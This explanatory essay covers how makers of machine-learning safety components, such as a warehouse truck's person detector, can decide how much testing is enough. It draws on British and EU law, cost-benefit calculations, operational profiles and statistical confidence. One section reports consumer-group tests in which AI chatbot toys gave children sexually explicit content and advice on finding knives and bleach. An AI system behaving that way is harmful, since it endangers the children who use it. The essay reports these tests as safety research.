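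- The maker expects to sell 1,000 trucks, each with 1,000 encounters a year for five years. With the flaw, they would miss people 10,000 times.
- One miss in 1,000 causes a permanently incapacitating injury, so the flaw would injure ten people. HSE's checklist values preventing each such injury at £207,200 in 2003 prices. Finding the flaw before release is therefore worth about £2.07 million, leaving out the cost of retraining.

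A flawed detector has about a 14 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 encounters without a miss (0.998 to the power of 1,000). The first batch therefore has a 17 per cent chance of exposing a flaw (the 20 per cent chance that the detector is flawed times the 86 per cent chance that a flawed detector misses at least once). If there are no misses, the chance that the detector is flawed falls to about 3 per cent, so the next batch is much less likely to change the decision.

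| Batch of 1,000 encounters, if earlier batches had no misses | Chance that it changes the decision | Expected value of harm prevented | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 17% | £358,000 | 0.06 |
| Second | 2.8% | £58,600 | 0.3 |
| Third | 0.4% | £8,100 | 2.5 |
| Fourth | 0.05% | £1,100 | 18 |

The first two batches cost less than their benefit, so the maker has to run them. The third costs 2.5 times its benefit, which is probably not a gross disproportion, so under Edwards the maker should run it too, even though an even balance of cost and benefit would rule it out. The fourth costs 18 times its benefit. HSE considers a factor above 10 unlikely even for the explosion that kills 20 people, and the factor should be lower for a truck that injures one person at a time.

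HSE also warns that the inputs to such calculations can be uncertain by a factor of 3 or more, so a measure that only just exceeds the limit is not clearly unreasonable. If the disproportion factor for the truck is 3, the fourth batch's ratio of cost to benefit is six times the limit. The maker therefore has a good case for stopping after 3,000 encounters without a miss. That number happens to match the one needed for 95 per cent confidence, but with other figures it would not.

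If the maker sold only 100 trucks, the third batch would cost about 25 times its benefit, and the maker could stop after 2,000 encounters. Yet someone working beside one of those trucks would be in as much danger as if the maker had sold 1,000. HSE's guidance says firms should assess the risk to a hypothetical individual, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. That is a good reason to combine the cost calculation with a limit on the miss rate.

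The weakest input is the 20 per cent chance of a flaw, because the maker has to guess it. A maker that put the chance at 1 per cent would find that even the second batch cost about eight times its benefit. It might then stop after the first, so on this reading overconfident makers have to do less testing.

An unsafe detector can also pass, because the calculation covers only flaws that the test encounters could expose. If nobody crouches in those encounters, no number of batches will reveal that the detector misses people who crouch. A sound detector fails if its maker stops after one batch when the second was worth its cost. The checklist does prevent some abuse, because a firm cannot use cost-benefit analysis to argue against a statutory duty. Nor can it use the analysis to reject good practice, unless it shows that its alternative is at least as effective.

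### Doing what the state of the art does

HSE's inspectors normally start with good practice. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that HSE recognises good practice after discussion with employers, unions, trade associations and others, and expects firms to follow it. When no good practice exists, as with some new technologies, firms compare the risk with the cost of reducing it.

In the EU, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) similarly advises machinery makers to base their risk assessment on current technical standards until harmonised standards are available. To avoid liability, it says, they should also consider the state of science and technology. The detector's maker would find out how competent makers of similar detectors test them, and do at least as much.

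Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, the state of the art can also excuse a maker from fully meeting a safety requirement. The requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art makes their objectives impossible to meet, the maker must design the machine to approach them as far as possible. A learned detector may well depend on this rule. One requirement is that errors in the logic of a control system must not lead to hazardous situations. If a miss counts as such an error, only a detector that never misses would comply in full. Where the state of the art makes that impossible, the maker would have to bring the miss rate as close to zero as it allows.

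The Machinery Regulation sets a demanding objective but does not require makers to state in advance how far they expect to fall short of it. Article 9 requires providers to commit to a threshold before testing, but lets them choose it, and also requires them to reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Neither provision mentions cost, although a court might consider it when deciding what is feasible or what the state of the art allows. If the court did not, a maker would find it harder to rely on the cost of the fourth batch in the EU than in Britain.

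The Baker case shows how a firm can follow accepted practice and still harm people. *Case Comment* (Woods, 2011) reports that the claimant worked in a Nottinghamshire factory from 1971 to 1989 and lost hearing from noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 code of practice recommended a limit of 90 decibels. The UK Supreme Court (2011) decided by three to two in favour of the employers. The majority judged safety by the knowledge and standards of the time, and held that an average employer could rely on the code until the late 1980s. Because such an employer would then have needed time to introduce protection, the majority held that it was not liable before 1990.

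Two better-informed companies, Meridian and Pretty Polly, were potentially liable from 1985 because they had understood the risk by 1983. The same reasoning could discourage makers from looking for weaknesses in their detectors, since those that know more have to do more. The duty of research in section 6(2) counteracts this, because a maker that avoids finding out may breach it.

As UNM's guide suggests, makers of learned detectors do not yet have much established practice to follow. HSE adds that a practice can be universal in an industry without being good practice. If every maker tested its detectors only in bright aisles, all would be following industry practice, but none would know what happened in dim ones. A safe detector can also fail on this reading if its maker uses a new test method and cannot prove that it is as good as the accepted one.

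### Being no worse than what it replaces

HSE allows departures from good practice only if the alternative is at least as effective, so the maker can also test the detector by comparing it with what it replaces. If it replaces a laser scanner, the maker can run both through the same encounters and count the misses. Comparing it with a human driver is harder, because few warehouses are likely to know how often their drivers fail to stop for people in time.

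This could allow an unsafe detector onto the market if the driver was worse. If drivers missed 1 person in 400, a detector that missed 1 in 500 would be an improvement, even though that is twice the target rate. HSE would probably not accept this, because it expects firms to choose the option with the lowest remaining risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. Doing better than the driver is not enough if adding a scanner to the camera would cheaply prevent most of the misses.

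Who is in danger can also change even when the totals are equal. A scanner and a detector might each miss 1 person in 1,000, but the scanner's misses might be spread evenly while the detector's mostly involve people in dark coats.

A safe detector can fail the comparison if the old equipment was exceptionally good. A detector that missed 1 person in 5,000 would be five times better than the target, but worse than a scanner that missed 1 in 10,000. A new warehouse may have no old equipment to compare the detector with. For new installations, HSE suggests starting from an option already known to be reasonably practicable, such as existing good practice.

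### Whether open wording is a strength

Weighing the cost of further tests fits section 6 best, because the reasonably practicable standard in paragraph (a) also limits the testing duty in paragraph (b). But the maker cannot weigh that cost without a maximum miss rate, since it has to know which results would stop the release. The Act leaves the maker to set the maximum and weigh the cost.

The best argument for this openness is that it lets the duty adapt. HSE calls the flexibility of "reasonably practicable" a "great advantage" because firms can choose their own methods, which supports innovation. Parliament passed section 6 decades before anyone put a learned detector on a warehouse truck, and the wording can still apply to one. A fixed figure can be dangerous, as in Baker, where employers could rely on the 90-decibel limit for more than 15 years even though it left some workers unprotected.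 A fixed protocol for detectors might go out of date faster, and makers could train their detectors to pass it.

The best argument against this flexibility is that makers do not know when they have done enough testing, although a breach is a criminal offence. HSE accepts that the flexibility has drawbacks, because both firms and inspectors have to use judgement. In British Safety Council's *AI in the workplace*, the solicitor Hannah Burton calls testing AI critical and suggests that firms using AI could defend themselves by showing a thorough risk assessment, prompt safety measures, training and regular reviews, but she does not say how much testing would be enough. Of two honest makers with the same detector, one could put the chance of a flaw at 20 per cent and stop testing after 3,000 encounters, while the other could put it at 1 per cent and stop after 1,000. The one that tested less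 would sell its trucks sooner and more cheaply, and a court might consider only after an accident whether it had tested enough.

Open wording works well where good practice shows what it requires, as it does for most workplace hazards. There is little good practice so far for learned detectors, so uncertainty about what testing is necessary is a serious weakness. British makers could reduce it without a change in the law by borrowing the useful part of Article 9. Before testing, they could write down the limit on the miss rate, their assumed chance of a flaw, and the result at which they will stop. An inspector who thought a 1 per cent chance of a flaw too optimistic could then challenge that figure.

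## Stating the use, the users and the failure to be tested

A test result means something only if the maker has first written down where the truck works, who is around it, what counts as a failure, and how often a failure is tolerable. With only a limit of 1 miss in 1,000 encounters, two honest testers could disagree about whether the same detector passed. One might test in a bright hall with people walking upright, and count a miss only when the truck touches somebody. The other might test in dim aisles with people bending down to low shelves, and count a miss whenever the truck stops less than half a metre from somebody.

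Developers often skip this and measure whatever is easy to measure. In *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues (2026) asked 22 practitioners which properties of a model they usually test or should test. About 19 per cent of the 128 answers concerned the quality of predictions, mostly accuracy, and no other topic exceeded about 6 per cent. The survey was small, and its question did not separate what people do from what they think they should do. But Lewis and colleagues offer a plausible explanation: in many organisations, a separate team or an outside contractor develops the model, often without being told what the system needs.

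### From the hazard to a measure on data

The truck's maker can start instead from the accident it wants to prevent and work towards the model. With invented figures, the steps are:

1. The hazard is that the truck strikes a person.
2. The safety requirement is that the truck stops before it touches anyone in its path.
3. The requirement on the model is a distance and a time. At 2 metres per second, the truck rolls 1 metre before its brakes take hold and another 2 metres while braking. To leave 1 metre to spare, the command to brake has to come while the person is still 4 metres away. The maker expects the detector to recognise people from 6 metres. The truck covers the 2 metres in between in one second, so the detector has one second to find the person.
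4. The measure on data is a count. The camera takes 10 images in that second, and the truck brakes once the detector has found a person in 5 of them. The encounter is a miss if the detector finds the person in 4 images or fewer.

An error early in this chain carries through to the end. If dust on the floor stretches the braking distance to 3 metres, the command has to come at 5 metres, which leaves half a second and 5 images. The detector would have to find the person in all 5. A detector that passed on a clean floor could therefore fail, unchanged, on a dusty one.

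Some collisions would also happen however good the detector is. If somebody steps out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead, the truck cannot stop in time. The maker has to decide in advance whether to count such cases. Leaving them out assesses the detector more fairly, but the truck would still hit people, so the maker then needs another safeguard, such as slowing the truck at the end of every rack.

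Testing cannot determine how many failures are tolerable. In the earlier cost calculation, each truck had 1,000 encounters a year and 1 miss in 1,000 caused a permanently incapacitating injury. At the target rate, each truck fails to stop for one person a year, and a fleet of 1,000 trucks causes about one such injury a year. If the maker considers that too many, it has to tighten the target or make each miss less harmful, for example by lowering the truck's speed.

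### Why accuracy per image is the wrong measure

Accuracy per image is the share of images that the detector labels correctly. It is a natural score for a developer, whose test set consists of labelled images, but it is a poor measure of whether the truck stops. If the truck works 4,000 hours a year, it has one encounter every four hours, during which its camera takes 144,000 images. Only 10 of them fall in the second when the detector has to find the person. If nobody is in the path in the other images, a detector that never reported anyone would score more than 99.99 per cent.

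Counting only the images that contain a person is better, but it still does not measure how often the truck fails to stop. In 1,000 encounters with 10 images each, a detector that misses the person in one image per encounter has an error rate of 10 per cent, yet the truck stops every time. Another detector misses the person in only 60 images, or 0.6 per cent, but the misses come in runs of six, one run in each of ten encounters. The truck fails to stop in all ten, which is ten times the target rate.

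Runs like this are likely because consecutive images are a tenth of a second apart and nearly identical. If the detector fails on a dark coat against a dark shelf in one image, it will probably fail in the next.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives a performance limit for a neural network (a common type of trained model) from an aircraft safety requirement. The network detects No Entry signs in camera images while the aircraft taxis, and the system alerts the pilots if they approach one. Pai follows an earlier safety assessment that rated a faulty alert as a minor hazard, for which aviation guidance tolerates a probability of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. He divides that allowance among the parts of the system and allows for an average of two signs per flight. The network's failures to confirm a sign must therefore occur in fewer than 2 in 10,000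 taxi operations.

The component looks for the sign in 12 images and confirms it if at least 6 contain a detection, so it fails if it misses the sign in 7 or more. If p is the chance of a miss in any one image, and misses are independent, the probability of exactly k misses is C(12, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(12 − k), where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. Adding this up for k from 7 to 12 gives the probability of failure. p can be as high as about 0.124 within the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which gives one failure in about 20,000. By the same formula, the truck's detector could miss up to 14 per cent of images and still meet its target.

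These tolerant figures are based on the assumption that misses are independent, which Pai concedes is false because the images form a connected sequence. If all the misses came in complete sequences instead, a network that missed 10 per cent of images would miss 10 per cent of signs, 500 times the limit. Pai says that the formula may be used to set requirements but not to verify them, and that the tester has to use realistic sequences. That works only if the tester also checks the limit on missed signs directly, because a network can meet the per-image requirement and still exceed that limit. The per-image figure is a useful target for training the model, but whoever has to show that the truck is safe should count encounters with signs.

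Pai also leaves out false alarms, and acknowledges that this makes his requirements too optimistic. Braking after 2 detections instead of 5 would make the truck stop for more people, but also for more shadows and reflections, and staff who lost patience might switch the detector off.

### Operating conditions and how often they occur

Even a count of encounters depends on which encounters the tester chose. The maker therefore has to describe the operating conditions, meaning the places, tasks, people and circumstances the truck is intended for. These might be indoor warehouses with level floors, a stated minimum brightness and a clean camera lens. The people include anyone who might cross the truck's path, such as delivery drivers and visitors, as well as the staff who assign its jobs. The maker can exclude cold stores if it can keep the truck out of them, but it cannot exclude people who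 crouch just because they are hard to detect, since warehouse staff can be expected to crouch.

The maker also needs the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in real use. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, explains why with a system that tells dogs from cats. It recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs, and its supplier wants to promise a German customer 90 per cent accuracy. Two testers each use 1,000 pictures:

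| Pictures | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| In proportion to dogs and cats in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

The system passes one test and fails the other, although both testers counted correctly. Either could have reached 90.7 per cent by weighting the results for dogs and cats by their actual proportions.

The surroundings of a driverless train are harder to weight than two animals. Wiesbrock models them by listing what can occur there, such as types of track, signals, weather and road vehicles, and dividing each property into a few values. Every combination of values is a class, for example a sharp curve on a regional line in strong wind, and every class needs a probability. There are too many probabilities to fill in by hand, so the modeller states only how often each value occurs on its own and uses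 simple functions to describe how the values are connected, such as there being fewer pedestrians on rainy days. An algorithm then calculates the probabilities of the combinations. The tester can draw test cases at random from the model, or sort existing tests into its classes and reweight their results.

The same calculation works for the truck. The detector in the earlier example misses half the people who crouch. If it never misses anyone else, a tester who makes crouching people 1,000 of the 10,000 test encounters, to learn more about crouching, counts 500 misses. The maker can find the miss rate in a particular warehouse by multiplying the miss rate in each condition by that condition's share of encounters there and adding the results.

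| Encounters | Share with somebody crouching | Misses per 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| The test | 10% | 50 |
| A warehouse that moves whole pallets | 0.2% | 1 |
| A warehouse where staff pick goods from low shelves | 2% | 10 |

The detector just meets the limit in one warehouse and exceeds it tenfold in the other, with the same test results. A maker that described the use only as "for use in warehouses" could not say whether the detector had passed.

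Reweighting can't supply a missing result if nobody crouched in the test. If only a few people did, giving their results a large weight magnifies the effect of chance, so the maker has to recalculate how certain the reweighted result is. Wiesbrock says the classes should be divided until the system is likely to fail equally often throughout each one, though he admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. He argues that any approximation of the real conditions is better than none, and reports that in earlier experiments even rough models did significantly better than choosing combinations without regard to their frequency.

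That is too lenient for a profile whose errors favour the maker. A maker that assumed a crouching rate of 0.2 per cent when the true rate was 2 per cent would declare a failing detector safe. Wiesbrock does suggest comparing the model with real statistics, and the truck's maker could do this by counting postures in video from a few customers' aisles. He also proposes using the model as a requirements document that the customer and the developer agree on before testing. The assumed 0.2 per cent would then be another written figure that an inspector could challenge.

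Even a weighted average can hide a dangerous condition such as crouching. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) tested a detector on images of road traffic. It recognised 65 per cent of the people overall, but only 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Weighting each situation by its frequency left the overall figure unchanged but made its stated uncertainty about 21 times larger, partly because some situations had so few examples. Like all per-image measures, their score has the weakness of counting a distant pedestrian as much as one in front of the car. The difference between conditions is still a good reason for the truck's maker to set a limit for each important condition as well as for the average.

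### A toy whose inputs nobody can list

The truck's maker can at least describe what the camera will see. Some toys now talk through a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nobody can list in advance everything a child might say to such a toy, and the model may answer the same question differently on different days.

The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an American advocacy group, tested four of these toys for its annual toy-safety survey. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) report in *Trouble in Toyland 2025* that some would discuss sexually explicit topics in depth or advise where a child could find matches or knives. One introduced sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. Companies marketed such toys for ages 3 to 12, although the toys relied largely on the technology of adult chatbots, which developers such as OpenAI did not recommend for children. In January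 2026 Common Sense Media, another American non-profit, tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, and rated their overall risk "Unacceptable" (*AI Risk Assessment*, 2026).

PIRG tested seven toys in 2026, and the makers' repairs had mixed results, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). FoloToy had temporarily suspended sales after the 2025 tests, and its teddy bear, Kumma, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review", but its plastic bunny again gave sexually explicit answers and told a researcher where to look for bleach, knives and plastic bags. A stuffed panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives.

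Amazon now requires brands that sell AI toys to obtain approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. It removed toys from at least eight brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, which said it was still unclear how Amazon would approve toys in future (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). A California law will soon ban the sale of AI toys for four years (KQED, *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*). More than 155 groups and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to keep the toys off sale until independent testing showed they were safe. A laboratory could not do that testing without knowing who the users are, what counts as a failure and how many failures are acceptable.

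The users are the easiest part to write down, but sellers have been careless even about that. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A toy's instructions for lighting a match might be acceptable for a 16-year-old but not for a 3-year-old, so a tester could not have judged them from such a listing. A written statement of use would force the maker to choose an age and accept the consequences.

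The maker can define the failure by listing what the toy must not say, even without knowing everything children will ask. The list will never be complete. Tangermann (2026), in *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents*, reports that NBC News got a plush cat to describe historical atrocities, including executions, in graphic detail. A list that covered only sex and household dangers would not have ruled out those answers.

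The maker should also count failures per conversation. The filters in the GoLabs and Alilo toys became less reliable as conversations went on, so a tester who restarted the toy before each of a thousand questions could have missed the problem. Isolated errors matter more for the toys than for the truck, because a single answer about where to find the knives is already a failure, while the truck can overlook a person in one image and still stop.

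The tolerable failure rate is the hardest part to state. PIRG's researchers are adults who raised dangerous subjects on purpose, so their tests show that a toy can fail but not how often it fails with children. A maker could fairly object that few three-year-olds will ask about sex, but not that few will ask about matches. To estimate a rate, the maker would need an operational profile of what children of each age talk about and for how long. Collecting one means recording children, which Murray and colleagues list among the dangers of these toys. Wiesbrock's classes would not help much, because a toy might refuse one request for a knife and answer another that a tester had put in the same class.

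A statement of use can still help by narrowing the product until somebody can test it. If the filters weaken in long conversations, the maker can end each conversation after ten minutes and test conversations of up to that length. The maker could go further and let the model choose only among replies that people have approved. A tester could then read every reply in advance, though children could still say anything to the toy, and it would lose much of the open-ended conversation that sells it.

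## Working out how many tests are needed

Once the truck's maker has written down what counts as a miss and how often each condition occurs, it can calculate how many encounters to test. Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p, so the chance of no miss in any one encounter is 1 − p. If the encounters are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds for another, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)^n.

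A detector that misses exactly 1 person in 1,000 has a 90 per cent chance of getting through 100 encounters without a miss, a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000, and a 5 per cent chance of getting through 2,995. If the maker sees no miss in 2,995 encounters, then either the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000 or the detector has had luck that comes at most one time in 20. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. For any limit p, the maker needs the smallest whole number n that satisfies

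n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small p the answer is close to 3 divided by p. If the maker wants to allow one miss, it has to add the chance of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), and keep the total at or below 5 per cent. The costs in the table use the earlier invented price of £20 per encounter.

| Limit on the miss rate | Encounters, no miss allowed | Encounters, one miss allowed | Cost with no miss allowed |
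|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | £60,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | £600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | about 4.7 million | £60 million |

Allowing a miss requires a longer test but makes a good detector more likely to pass. A detector that misses 1 person in 10,000, a tenth of the first limit in the table, passes the 2,995-encounter test 74 per cent of the time and the longer test 92 per cent of the time. A detector exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing each test.

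The maker has to choose between the two tests before it starts. Suppose it plans for 2,995 encounters, sees one miss, and then decides to continue to 4,740. A detector at the limit now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5 to 7.6 per cent.

A truck in ordinary work has an encounter about once every four hours, so one truck would need three years to collect 2,995 of them. A crew that staged one every minute would need 50 hours. To stage 3 million encounters, the same crew would have to work day and night for almost six years.

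### Encounters that are too much alike

The maker is unlikely to find 2,995 different people to walk in front of a truck. It might instead hire 100 volunteers and have each do so about 30 times. Each volunteer's 30 results would then be correlated. If the detector has trouble distinguishing a volunteer's coat from the shelves, many of that person's encounters will probably go badly, and if the coat is easy to distinguish, nearly all will go well.

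The within-person correlation measures how alike one person's results are. It is 0 if one result does not help predict the same person's other results, and 1 if all of a person's results are the same. The maker estimates the equivalent number of independent encounters by dividing the total number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of encounters per person and r is the correlation. With 30 encounters per person and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 2,995 encounters are equivalent to about 440 independent ones. If there are no misses, 440 independent encounters support an upper limit on the miss rate of about 1 in 150, far from the target of 1 in 1,000. The method is approximate, especially when misses are very rare, but it shows how much evidence can be lost by testing the same people repeatedly.

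Using the same volunteers more often hardly helps. With 100 people and a correlation of 0.2, the test can never give more information than 500 independent encounters would. To match 2,995 independent encounters, the maker would need about 680 people with 30 encounters each, or about 1,080 people with five each. The second plan takes more recruiting but only about 5,400 encounters, compared with about 20,400 for the first.

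Differences between aisles, cameras and times of day cause the same problem. Herd and colleagues therefore count each situation separately and assume the failure rate is roughly constant only within a situation. Each situation and each group of users then needs enough encounters of its own.

### Testing again on the same encounters

The maker can save money by recording the encounters on video and running each new version of the detector on the recordings. Suppose the first version misses 6 people in 2,995 encounters, or about 1 in 500. As Wiesbrock points out, the developers cannot simply find and correct a faulty line of code. They instead add pictures resembling the six people to the training images and retrain the detector, which then misses nobody when they run it on the recordings again.

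The formula now gives a miss rate below 1 in 1,000, but the developers have fitted the detector to the test. If the retraining taught the detector to recognise those six people and little else, it will still miss about 1 person in 500 in a real warehouse.

Using new recordings for each version solves that problem, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that a detector passes by luck. A detector at the limit, which misses 1 person in 1,000, has a 5 per cent chance of passing a fresh test. If a maker trains 20 such versions and gives each its own fresh test, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes. The maker can allow for this by making every test stricter. If it plans for two attempts, a detector at the limit can have only a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each one, which takes 3,688 encounters per attempt. Planning for ten attempts takes about 5,300 encounters each.

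The easiest way to guard against misleading passes from repeated testing is to hold back one set of test encounters and use it only once, on the version the maker intends to sell. An inspector who sees a result with no failures should ask how many earlier versions failed the same test.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

The argument about sample size is older than learned detectors. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, applied the same formula to software such as flight controls. They considered systems whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than 1 in a billion. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10 billion hours. A tester would wait an average of about 1.1 million years to see the first failure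 with one copy, or about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Some engineers hoped to avoid this problem by tracking how quickly a program improved as they removed its bugs. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. The method is even weaker for a learned detector, because retraining can change its responses to inputs it used to handle correctly.

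The length of the test depends heavily on how often the system has to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a month, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days would be enough testing to meet the same target. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to test per input, and that somebody also has to decide whether each answer was right. The truck's maker can also test faster than the detector is used, since the detector is needed only once every four hours and a crew can stage an encounter in a minute.

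Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to driverless cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20 per cent, the company would have to count 96 deaths. If driverless cars had the same death rate as human drivers, that would require 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

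Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "simply drive their way to safety", but their figures show that testing for less serious harm takes much less driving. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury or crash would be enough to show that driverless cars did no worse on these measures.

### What driverless cars' mileage shows

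Ten years later, Waymo alone has driven nearly the whole distance. Its robotaxis had covered 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo reports that the total reached 271.3 million by June 2026. Other operators publish little or nothing about their mileage, so it is hard to work out their crash rates from their crash counts.

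The evidence on injuries is strong. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. It counts 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

These are the company's own figures, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by another method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the crash reports for about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 68 per cent fewer such crashes per mile than for human drivers.

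That smaller sample had too few of the rarer crashes to interpret. Only one crash involved a pedestrian, so the true rate of such crashes could have been anywhere from 97 per cent below the human rate to 69 per cent above it. Waymo's larger total has removed most of that uncertainty, with 7 pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93.

Deaths remain the hardest to assess. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crash in the period they studied. But human drivers in those cities had about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. At that rate, only 1.1 would be expected in 50 million miles, and there would be a one in three chance of none. Waymo's headline figures combine deaths with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in its 271 million miles, that would be just short of the distance Kalra and Paddock required to show that the cars were no worse than people.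 Showing that they were twice as safe would take about 550 million miles without a death.

The mileage is also narrower evidence than its size suggests:

- Waymo's cities have little snow, and its cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes.
- Nearly half the miles its cars now drive in California carry no passenger, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. An empty car has nobody inside to injure, which lowers the injury rate even if the car crashes as often.
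- The total covers several years of software, so the average cannot show how the newest release drives.

Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough using a separate set of tests and arguments, which it calls a safety case, rather than the mileage. It makes this decision before the release and checks it afterwards against the crash record. This order matters for a testing duty because the truck's maker must have its evidence before the first sale, whereas Waymo collected the mileage and crash data with passengers aboard and other people on the road.

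### Adding earlier evidence to the test results

A maker usually knows something about its detector before the test, such as how its earlier detectors performed. The formula ignores this, which can lead the maker to trust a passing detector too much or too little. Suppose a maker trains 100 detectors, of which 99 miss 1 person in 1,000 and one never misses. About five of the 99 will pass a test of 2,995 encounters, and so will the good one. A detector that passes at 95 per cent confidence then has only about a 1 in 6 chance of being the good one.

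Bayesian methods start from a probability that the detector is good and revise it as the results come in. The earlier cost calculation, for example, started with a 20 per cent chance of a flaw and reduced it to about 3 per cent after 1,000 encounters without a miss. That example allowed for only two kinds of detector. A full calculation needs a probability for every possible miss rate, and nobody has the evidence to assign these probabilities.

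In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, such as an 80 per cent chance that the miss rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower. Many complete sets of probabilities for the possible miss rates fit that statement. The method finds the set that leaves the assessor with the least confidence after the test, and reports that level of confidence.

If the detector misses nobody, the worst list is easy to describe. It puts the whole 80 per cent on a miss rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that still fits the assessor's belief, and the other 20 per cent on a rate just above 1 in 1,000, the bad rate that is hardest to tell from a good one. After n encounters the confidence that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000 is

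0.8 × 0.9999^n / (0.8 × 0.9999^n + 0.2 × 0.999^n)

which reaches 95 per cent after 1,731 encounters. The result depends on the starting belief:

| Starting confidence that the miss rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Encounters without a miss for 95 per cent confidence that it is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

With good earlier evidence the maker can more than halve its testing, but with weak evidence it needs more than the 2,995 encounters in the basic formula. An overconfident maker can therefore still get away with less testing, though it gets no credit for anything it has not claimed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) suggest basing the starting confidence on independent test results, the rigour of development and experience with comparable systems,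 and using formal interviews to turn experts' judgements into probabilities.

### After a single failure

After one miss, a conservative assessor requires many more encounters. The most sceptical belief is now that a good detector would almost never miss, so the miss is strong evidence of a bad one. The strength of that evidence depends on the lowest miss rate the assessor considers possible. With a starting confidence of 80 per cent and a lowest possible rate of 1 in a million, the maker needs about 8,470 encounters with only that one miss. If the lowest rate is 1 in a billion, it needs about 15,370. If the assessor thinks a detector might never miss, no number of encounters is enough.

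Salako and Muhammad found that an assessor can make the same mistake without noticing. Their August 2026 paper considers software in a driverless car that checks the car's plans and intervenes when one is unsafe. The software can fail by intervening needlessly or by not intervening when it should. The assessor starts 90 per cent confident that the software meets a very strict accuracy target, and wants to be 95 per cent confident of a bound on its failure rate. The software runs without a failure until the assessor reaches 95 per cent confidence, and then fails once.

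In one version of the calculation, the assessor is certain that the total failure rate is no lower than some tiny figure, but assumes no minimum for each kind of failure. The assessor can then believe that good software never intervenes needlessly and that all its rare failures are of the other kind. Under that belief, if the software intervenes needlessly even once, the assessor must conclude that it is bad. Confidence in the software falls to zero, and no finite amount of failure-free running restores it.

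If the assessor can also set a minimum for each kind of failure, recovery is possible but slow. After about 900 billion correct decisions and one failure, the software needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions without a failure. An assessor who recorded the failure but not its kind would calculate about a thousandth of that number and believe the calculation was cautious.

The infinite result is mathematically sound, but it depends on a belief that few engineers would defend. Salako and Muhammad themselves cite a comparison of 16 pedestrian detectors on six sets of images, in which errors persisted. Anyone who has worked with such detectors expects both misses and false alarms from a good one, and can set a minimum for each. The finding is a good reason to record which kind of failure occurred and in what circumstances, but not to scrap a detector after one miss. Makers might like to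 argue that the truck has run perfectly since its one incident, and the finding does weaken that defence.

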